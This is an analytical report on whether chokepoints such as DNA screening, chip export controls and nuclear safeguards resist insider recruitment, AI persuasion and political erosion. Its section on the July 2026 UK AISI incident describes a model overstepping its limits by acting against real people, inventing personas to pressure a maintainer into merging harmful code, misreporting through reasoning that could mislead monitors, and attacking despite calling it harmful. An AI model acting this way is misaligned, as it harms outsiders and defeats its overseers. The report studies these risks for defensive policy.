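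*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material where investigators know what happened. In the other cases, thieves took bulk material without anyone noticing it was missing, and Bunn and Sagan see every reason to believe that insiders took that too. They also found that insiders commit a large share of thefts from heavily guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

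That finding describes thefts, whereas *k* describes staff. Suppose 100,000 people work with nuclear material, one of them steals some each year, and no outsider ever succeeds. Insiders would then commit every theft, even though only one employee in 100,000 stole anything that year. The finding is also some good news about chokepoints, because if outsiders almost never succeed without inside help, the fences and guards are probably working against them.

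The true number of insiders may be higher than the known cases suggest. In *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017), Bunn writes that major incidents involving insiders are rare, but that many people in nuclear organizations don't like to believe a colleague could be a threat. Managers who don't believe it are less likely to look for insiders among their staff.

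Insiders often act on their own grievances. Disgruntled workers were responsible for many of the known incidents at nuclear facilities, according to Bunn and Sagan. In one, someone detonated explosives on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel, apparently to send a message to management. If few employees turn against their employer unprompted, that is only weak evidence that few would do so after a skilled persuader had worked on them for months.

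Gatekeepers can themselves misuse the materials they control. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the controls on anthrax failed because they were designed to give people like him access to it.

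In the other case, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in October 1984. Both were Sikhs, and a few months earlier she had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine. A background check before the assault could not have found a motive that did not yet exist. The assault turned both men against her, a common-cause failure like the one at Fukushima, so having a second guard on duty did not protect her.

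### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, shows how much harm a persuasive leader can do with skilled followers. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) describes how the group developed its weapons. It draws on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The group had recruited trained scientists. Its chemists made sarin, but its biologists tried and failed to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin.

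Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference to the kind of skill each task needed. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist, so even an educated recruit could lack the right experience.

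A group that fails for lack of skill has not been stopped by a chokepoint, because no gatekeeper refused it anything. Aum bought chemicals through companies it set up, and it looked for botulinum bacteria in soil. The anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Restrictions on dangerous strains may have contributed to this, but the group may also have made a mistake.

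The exposure of Aum's sarin production probably did more than any gatekeeper to limit the deaths in the subway attack. On January 1, 1995, a Japanese newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the group's compound. Aum then destroyed most of its stock, and the sarin it used in March was a hurried, impure batch. This supports the argument that finding traces of a plot can be as valuable as a gatekeeper's refusal. But these traces came from making the weapon, not from an order a supplier turned down, and Aum still attacked before a planned police raid.

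AI is more likely to overcome a lack of skill than a supplier's refusal. An AI tutor might supply some of the skill that Endo lacked, though perhaps not the part that comes only from laboratory practice. An AI that could recruit an experienced bacteriologist would not have to teach anyone. Neither the tutoring nor the recruit would help if a DNA maker refused to fill an order. Aum's failure with biology is therefore weak evidence that chokepoints work, and it would be risky to expect the same failure again.

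Aum is also stronger evidence about helpers than about gatekeepers. Most of its scientists were valuable for what they knew, and were not guarding anything the group needed. Aum does show that a persuader can get educated people to take part in mass murder, but its leader had years to do it, and many of his followers lived in closed communities, which a chatbot can't easily arrange.

### Smuggled chips

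People inside the supply chain can also evade export controls for money. In October 2025, the owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US Justice Department said he and others had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers stood in for the real ones when inspectors came. The charges had not been tested in court when they were announced, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

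If the allegation about dummy servers is true, it exposes a weakness in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to have officers compare the chips in a data center with a declared inventory. An officer who only counts servers has to trust whoever set them up. Unannounced visits, or chips that report their own location, would make this kind of deception harder.

In both cases the gatekeepers are sellers, who earn more when they let a shipment through. No AI recruited anyone in either case, but an AI with money could offer sellers the same reward as any other smuggler. Salaried reviewers at a DNA maker have less to gain from approving a bad order, so using a single value of *k* for every chokepoint would be misleading.

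### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI system tried to win over a real gatekeeper without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve security puzzles on simulated computer networks. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI system took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

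In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source software project, where anyone can propose changes and a maintainer decides which to accept. The model invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code safely. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that some of the attempts had nearly worked and that alert people had stopped them rather than a dependable technical barrier.

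People who favor chokepoints can fairly count this as a success, because an ordinary review stopped the plan without any measure designed against AI persuasion. The institute's general security monitoring also detected suspicious traffic on July 28. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

The maintainer also faced a fairly easy test, because Mythos 5 approached as a stranger, and AI has so far had little success persuading strangers outside experiments. A maintainer who had used the same AI assistant every day for a year might have asked it whether the change was safe. This was also only one project, so we can't infer from the refusal how often other maintainers would refuse.

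Two details are worrying for anyone who relies on several reviewers and on exposure. The invented people could make it look as though others had independently judged the code to be good, which is the purpose of a second opinion. One AI agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so a gatekeeper who turns away one agent may have to deal with its successors.

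UK AISI concluded that the model was trying to finish its assigned task, and that flawed instructions sometimes made the task look impossible by permitted means. The model behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were sound. It was not seeking power, but that may not matter much to a gatekeeper, since a harmful change does the same damage whatever the goal behind it. The goal does matter for predicting what the AI will do next, because an agent that only wants to solve a puzzle has no reason to spend years cultivating an official.

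Later experiments cast doubt on two dedicated persuasion defenses, training and monitoring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed, but when left to continue its task, it attacked in every replay they observed. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays after they added a section with an instruction not to attack.

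A test that only put questions to Mythos 5 would therefore have given a falsely reassuring result. The model also often justified its actions with bad reasoning. For instance, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. They note that in an earlier incident, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's behavior because the model's reasoning seemed to excuse it.

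Six of the seven models in that experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic has suggested that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If better training is the reason, teaching models not to manipulate people is more promising than the Mythos 5 results suggest. But if the model held back only because it suspected a test, its restraint would not protect maintainers outside of tests.

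Gatekeepers inside AI companies are in a different position because they work with AI systems every day. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), Levy, Yang and Pelrine of the research organization FAR.AI report eight experts' estimates of how much a misaligned AI could raise the chance of a decision that undermines safety at these companies. The estimates varied widely but averaged about 20 to 30 percentage points.

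### Ways to protect gatekeepers

Money, conviction or fear may lead the people who run a chokepoint to approve a dangerous request. They may also approve it in good faith because an AI has made it look harmless. Most protections work much better in some of these cases than in others.

| Protection | What it stops best | What can get past it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and continued monitoring of staff | People who take a job to gain access; employees who show signs of debt, anger or unusual activity | An honest employee who believes a lie | Privacy, slower hiring and false alarms |
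| Multi-person approval | One employee who takes a bribe, changes sides or makes a mistake | A message or shared adviser that convinces everyone | Staff time and delay |
| Rotation | A relationship that takes months to build | A single quick request | Lost experience |
| Automated refusal | Any appeal to a reviewer's sympathy, greed or fear | Tampering with the software, or persuading those who set its rules | Refusals of legitimate requests |
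| Outside audit | Reviewers who have become careless or corrupt | One irreversible release before the next audit | Fees, and outsiders' access to confidential records |

Vetting works best against someone like Chail, who tried to join the police and the armed forces as part of his plan. It works badly against people recruited after they are hired, as the murder of Indira Gandhi shows. Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the insider problem. Continued monitoring can catch some of the people vetting misses through changes such as sudden debts or an engineer starting to open files unrelated to their work. It reveals little about a reviewer who has been deceived, because that reviewer is behaving honestly.

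False alarms are a major drawback of monitoring. Suppose an AI has recruited one of a company's 1,000 employees, and monitoring flags 90 percent of recruited employees but also 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 21 people, and at least 20 of them would be innocent. Investigating that many loyal employees takes time, and doing it clumsily could create the kind of resentment that leads some insiders to betray their employer.

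Multi-person approval works equally well against a bribed employee and a deceived one if the approvers judge independently. Most of its benefit depends on that independence, as the worked model's arithmetic for two approvers showed. To preserve it, a company can choose the second approver at random, withhold the first approver's reasons until the second has decided, and have the two use different AI assistants. After the Mythos 5 episode, it would also be sensible to confirm that each approver is a real and separate person.

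Levy and colleagues recommend requiring several people to authorize transfers of model weights, changes to the isolated environments where companies test AI, and changes in the direction of safety research. How much work this adds depends on how often such decisions come up. A DNA maker could require a second reviewer only for orders its software flags, which would leave most customers unaffected. Having two people carefully read every change to an AI company's code would take far more work, especially now that AI writes much of that code.

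Rotating licensing officers helps when an AI tries to win one over for months, because the officer may move to another desk before the effort succeeds. But the desk also loses the officer's knowledge, and someone who has read thousands of applications is more likely than a newcomer to notice an odd one. Rotation also achieves little if the persuader is an assistant that stays at the desk and remembers everything about the work. Levy and colleagues cite earlier research that proposes clearing an AI's stored memory, which would be the equivalent of rotating the assistant.

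Automated refusal leaves no reviewer to persuade. For example, a DNA maker's software could block a sequence from a dangerous virus and give ordinary staff no way to override it. But vaccine researchers sometimes need such sequences, so somebody has to be able to grant exceptions. The decision then moves from many reviewers to a few people. The company can protect them more thoroughly, but an AI would also have more reason to target them. An AI could also try to break into the software.

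An outside auditor can find a corrupt reviewer by sending trial orders. If a firm has five reviewers, one of whom approves everything, and the auditor sends one dangerous-looking order a month to a random reviewer, the corrupt one has a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of getting at least one within a year. But a recruited reviewer could pass every trial by refusing all suspicious orders except the one the AI had told them to expect. Audits are therefore better at finding carelessness than at finding a reviewer who is waiting for a particular request, and even a successful audit may come too late to protect model weights.

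### If vetting counts as part of the chokepoint

All five protections exist to guard DNA, chips, weights or sites, and they would be useful against spies and thieves even without AI. They are therefore part of the chokepoint, like the rule that two employees must approve an export of model weights. Someone who thinks chokepoints are enough can treat past insider cases as a reason to build better chokepoints, without conceding that dedicated persuasion defenses are needed.

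That reply is fair, but it changes the original argument, which was that a gatekeeper can refuse a dangerous request whatever persuaded the person who made it. A company that vets, pairs and rotates its gatekeepers has accepted that somebody may persuade them too. The revised argument is that chokepoints are enough if they are built to keep working after some of their staff have been persuaded. Many existing chokepoints fall far short of that standard. A DNA maker that ships a fragment of Ebola without asking any questions has a more basic problem than the risk that someone will recruit its reviewers.

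Counting vetting as part of the chokepoint is harmless if the company actually pays for the vetting, but this wider label can also hide a weakness. Levy and colleagues observe that research on AI control, which looks for ways to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned, implicitly treats human oversight as scarce but reliable, and not as a target. A safety plan that lists "human approval" as a barrier may get full credit for it even if nobody has asked who could persuade the human.

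Even when both sides agree on the labels, they disagree about the honest gatekeeper whom an AI has deceived. General protections help least in this case, especially when all the reviewers rely on the same system. One side can answer that reviewers should check important facts without AI. That may be practical for a few dozen suspicious DNA orders, but it is much harder for an engineer at an AI company who has to judge a long piece of code that an AI wrote and that only another AI has time to read in full.

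A dedicated defense, such as a second AI that checks the messages gatekeepers receive, might then be worth having. In early experiments with no human participants, Levy and colleagues found that AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions when they could see the underlying documents, but could not spot it without them. A monitor would thus need access to the same records as the system it was watching, which would make it more expensive and increase the amount of confidential information it could leak.

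The two sides can also disagree about who should act. A small DNA maker can protect its reviewers but can't retrain another company's model, while the model's developer can stop the model from contacting strangers unprompted. After the July incident, UK AISI decided to tighten its control of internet access during tests. This keeps an AI from reaching anyone outside, including gatekeepers, and nobody has to judge whether a message is manipulative, but it doesn't help when the AI's job is to talk to people.

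A company can vet and rotate its reviewers, but nobody can do that with the voters and politicians who shape the rules those reviewers follow.

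## How chip and gene-synthesis controls have held up politically

In the worked model, *c* is the chance that the rule behind a chokepoint is gone when an AI's helper arrives. A rule can be lost through *political erosion*, the weakening of a control through repeal, exemptions, delay or lack of enforcement. American controls on AI chips and synthetic DNA have undergone most of these since 2022, though governments have also tightened both, sometimes within months of loosening them. Ordinary politics is enough to explain these changes, so they give some idea of how stable the rules are before a persuasive AI tries to influence them.

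### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules. The table lists its main changes to those rules and the most likely cause of each, though several had more than one cause.

| Date | Change | Effect | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China | Tighter | Judgment on the merits |
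| October 2023 | New thresholds cover slower chips designed for China; Chinese-owned firms abroad also need licenses | Tighter | Judgment on the merits |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule requires licenses worldwide | Tighter | Judgment on the merits, by an outgoing government |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter | Judgment on the merits |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the diffusion rule | Looser | Change of government |
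| July 2025 | The government promises licenses for the H20 | Looser | Lobbying and bargaining with China |
| September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to firms that blacklisted companies own | Tighter | Judgment on the merits |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule | Looser | Bargaining with China |
| January 2026 | BIS starts considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case | Looser | Lobbying |
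| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms abroad still need licenses | Tighter | Discovery of a gap |
| November 2026 | Licenses cover data centers that rent computing power to Chinese firms | Tighter | Judgment on the merits, during a scandal |

Officials in the Biden administration wanted to keep China from using American chips for military AI. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, soon designed a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to change the rule's thresholds.

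Those early rules have mostly lasted, but the government abandoned, reversed or suspended each of the three new controls of 2025 within about four months.

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule a week before it left office. According to a summary on JD Supra, the rule required licenses worldwide for the most advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had opposed it publicly, and President Trump was visiting the Gulf, where governments wanted American chips. BIS also said that the rule burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. It isn't possible to tell how much each of these mattered, but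 a government that had written the rule itself would probably have kept it.

The announcement also opened an apparently unintended gap. Reuters reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said it let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, without a license. An industry source quoted in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia's top chips reach Chinese* estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms this way.

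The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed a year later that these firms had needed licenses since November 2023. The law firm Greenberg Traurig agrees that the older requirement had remained in force throughout. If so, the control was legally in force for a year while many sellers behaved as if it were not. The guidance let data centers keep using the chips they already had. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 of using restricted Blackwell chips in Thailand, probably to train its models.

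Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a license anyway, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that it would get its licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so lobbying and bargaining both seem to have contributed. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, which gave the government a financial interest in the trade it was restricting.

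Trump went further in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse such applications, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets it consider them case by case if the seller certifies, among other things, that the sale won't delay any American order. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips first. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change such rules without asking for public comments.

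Bargaining with China almost entirely explains why the Affiliates Rule was suspended. The rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm that those companies owned at least half of. When it came out, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said his agency was "closing the loopholes", according to the research firm Kharon. Six weeks later, the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the rule on hold. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its own new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

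As an unusual safeguard, the suspended rule was set to return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security acted. After another round of trade talks, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return to January 2027. China extended several of its own suspensions by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. A control that officials adopt partly to have something to trade will probably not last long.

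Ten days after that extension, BIS tightened other controls with its rule on renting computing power. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the places that need licenses because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A day after the rule took effect, Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials.

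### What Congress has done

Many members of Congress have wanted stricter chip rules than the president, but for most of this period they did not get them. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. That figure is an opponent's accusation, but even if it is right, $5 million is only about 0.2 percent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in a recent quarter from selling less advanced chips in China.

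Lawmakers tried again in July 2026, when they moved to put three chip measures into the next defense bill. Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the White House to have the measures removed or softened (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Someone also reportedly paid more than 80 influencers to praise chip exports to China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*). In late October, White House officials were still giving congressional staff their comments on the proposals (*Nvidia's Next Headache*, The Information).

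A scandal then changed the politics. Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing a "developing consensus" for limits on exports. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

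At the same hearing, on December 3, Huang said that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying "that door must be slammed shut". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had never met an American of either party who thought the Chinese military should have American AI. Shortly before the hearing, Scott had given the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the defense bill. As Faisal describes them:

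- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

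Congress had not yet passed the bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump would have to sign it, because he wants the military spending it contains. The article also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent.

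The bills and most of the evidence of smuggling predated the scandal, which made it politically harder to side with Nvidia. The episode is encouraging for anyone who relies on chip controls, since a company with enormous resources and the president's support could not keep the measures off the agenda. But the timing of a major security law depended partly on an executive's private life.

### The case for looser chip rules

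Calling every relaxation "erosion" assumes that the stricter rule was right. Huang argues that licensed sales to China preserve American influence, and that a ban would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips stay dependent on an American company. If they can't buy those chips, they have to get their software working on Huawei's, and Huawei can then sell the result to the rest of the world. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

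*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument about countries that are neither allies nor rivals of the United States. It warns that the diffusion rule might have created what it was meant to prevent, a separate set of AI technology led by China. Malaysia was on its way to becoming the world's third-largest data center country, and India, Indonesia and the Gulf states had similar plans. A government that can't get American chips for such projects has good reason to look elsewhere. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt makes the domestic version of the case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), where he asks lawmakers to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American industry.

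Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Scissors and Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether Huang or the supporters of controls are right. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so nobody has seen what a large, legal trade would do to Huawei. A group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. Supporters can argue that the gap would be smaller without controls, and Huang's side can argue that four years of controls have achieved very little.

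At least some of the loosening may therefore have corrected a mistake. For the chokepoint argument, though, how quickly the rules changed matters more than whether each decision was wise. A safety plan that relies on chip controls in 2030 has to allow for several more reversals by then.

### Gene-synthesis rules

DNA screening has drawn less political attention than chip controls, and less money is at stake. In April 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. Suppliers only had to attest that they complied. Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office but left the framework in place for a few months. The purchasing requirement was due to take effect in late April 2025.

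On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace its framework for gene-synthesis screening. The order was mainly about risky experiments on viruses, and a different government would probably not have issued it. But its call for a "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" system was a reasonable criticism of the framework, because a supplier's own word is hard to verify. In July, the administration promised in its AI Action Plan to require screening and enforce it.

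The deadline passed in August 2025 with no replacement, leaving researchers and suppliers unsure how much of the old framework they still had to follow. The new policy on certified suppliers arrived in November 2026, fifteen months late. It won't take full effect until October 2027, about two and a half years after the first requirement was due to apply.

There is little sign that DNA makers lobbied for this delay or that anyone in government opposed screening. The replacement is stricter than the original. The most likely explanation is that a small office had other priorities. Unlike with Nvidia, this wasn't a political fight, but it leaves the same gap in controls. Members of the industry consortium could keep screening voluntarily during the delay.

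The White House policy leaves out private laboratories and individuals, and Congress has not passed a law to cover them. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill, failed to pass. In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require DNA makers to screen orders from all customers.

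European governments have moved in the same direction, also slowly. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening across the European Union, but it needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Safety campaigners and researchers have been the main advocates for these measures. They have argued mainly on the merits and have been ignored more often than opposed.

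### Why some controls last

The classic reason to expect controls to weaken comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a chip control prevents $10 billion of harm, spread evenly across the American public. Each person gains about $30, too little to justify lobbying for the control. Nvidia may lose billions from it, so the company has good reason to spend heavily on lobbying against it. Support for DNA screening is similarly diffuse.

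Olson's theory explains the H20 and H200 decisions fairly well. It is worse at explaining the 2022 and 2023 rules, which survived most of what Nvidia could do against them. Part of the reason is that some supporters of chip controls are also a concentrated interest. Members of the intelligence and armed services committees build careers on national security, so they don't need a financial stake to support the controls. A scandal can temporarily give the rest of Congress a similar motivation.

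Companies may also want a control for their own benefit. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own advantage, for instance to keep competitors out. Microsoft publicly supported the Gain AI Act, which would have given it priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions Amodei recommends, whatever his reasons. A DNA maker that already pays for screening has an interest in making its cheaper rivals pay too.

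A control can therefore last because somebody profits from it, but profit doesn't guarantee that it will. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program required security plans at plants holding dangerous chemicals. The chemical industry's main trade association wanted to keep the program, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. But it had an expiry date, so an opponent could end it by preventing a decision. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program expired a few days later.

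Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens after a reform passes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the groups that had lost their tax breaks were still there, and Congress gradually gave many of them new ones. Airline deregulation lasted much better. New airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their routes or went bankrupt, and Congress abolished the agency that had set fares. Within a few years, hardly anyone could have gone back to the old system without large losses.

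By Patashnik's standard, the chip rules of 2025 were very weak. They left Nvidia as rich and as opposed to them as before, and created no new businesses that needed them. The diffusion rule also had a four-month gap between publication and compliance, when few companies had reason to spend money on it. The new DNA policy faces the same danger until October 2027. Once suppliers have paid for certification, they will have something to lose if a later president drops the requirement, but opponents have almost a year to attack the policy before suppliers have that stake in it.

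Rules can also stop working even if nobody changes them. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this *drift* in a 2004 article on American social policy. For example, a minimum wage drifts when it stays the same while prices rise. Chip controls drifted almost immediately, because the 2022 rule remained in force while the A800, a slightly different chip, did much of the same work. Reuters describes another case, in which lawmakers criticized Lutnick because the administration refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to its trade blacklist. An out-of-date blacklist looks as strict as a current one to anyone who doesn't know which names are missing.

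DNA screening can become outdated at least as easily. Software that compares an order with known pathogens becomes less useful if AI can design a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble any of them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening tools had missed many such redesigned toxins, and they worked with suppliers on a patch. That was a good outcome, but someone had to look for the problem first, and a rule requiring one version of the software would have kept the flaw in place.

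### Nuclear and chemical comparisons

Nuclear export controls are about fifty years old, so they offer a longer test. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales. From 1992 its members required customers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India, which had a weapons program, would not accept this condition.

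In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules. President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner, in part to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Every member had to consent, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out. They gave way after heavy American pressure and a renewed Indian promise not to test weapons. India also agreed to inspections of its civilian facilities, but not its military ones.

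India's 2008 exemption from nuclear export controls resulted mainly from bargaining with another state, as with the Affiliates Rule, and business lobbying helped. India's own 1974 bomb test had led to the controls. The exemption came 34 years after that test, required the agreement of more than 40 governments, and left the conditions in place for everyone else. A person trying to get plutonium in 2009 would have found it no easier than in 2007. Exemptions for particular states matter greatly for the balance of power, but they may do little for an individual who follows an AI.

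The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has held up even better. It bans the weapons outright, and 193 states belong to it. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, with strong support from the American chemical industry. The treaty's designers had given companies a financial reason to support it by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The industry's trade association expected companies to lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

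The treaty has survived, but it hasn't fully worked. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. When Congress wrote the treaty into American law, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exemption that other countries could copy. A treaty against states' arsenals is also only partly comparable to a screening rule. Few governments now want to be seen with nerve gas, but many companies and universities have good reasons to want advanced chips and synthetic DNA, so controls on them will always face some honest opposition.

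### Designs that resist reversal

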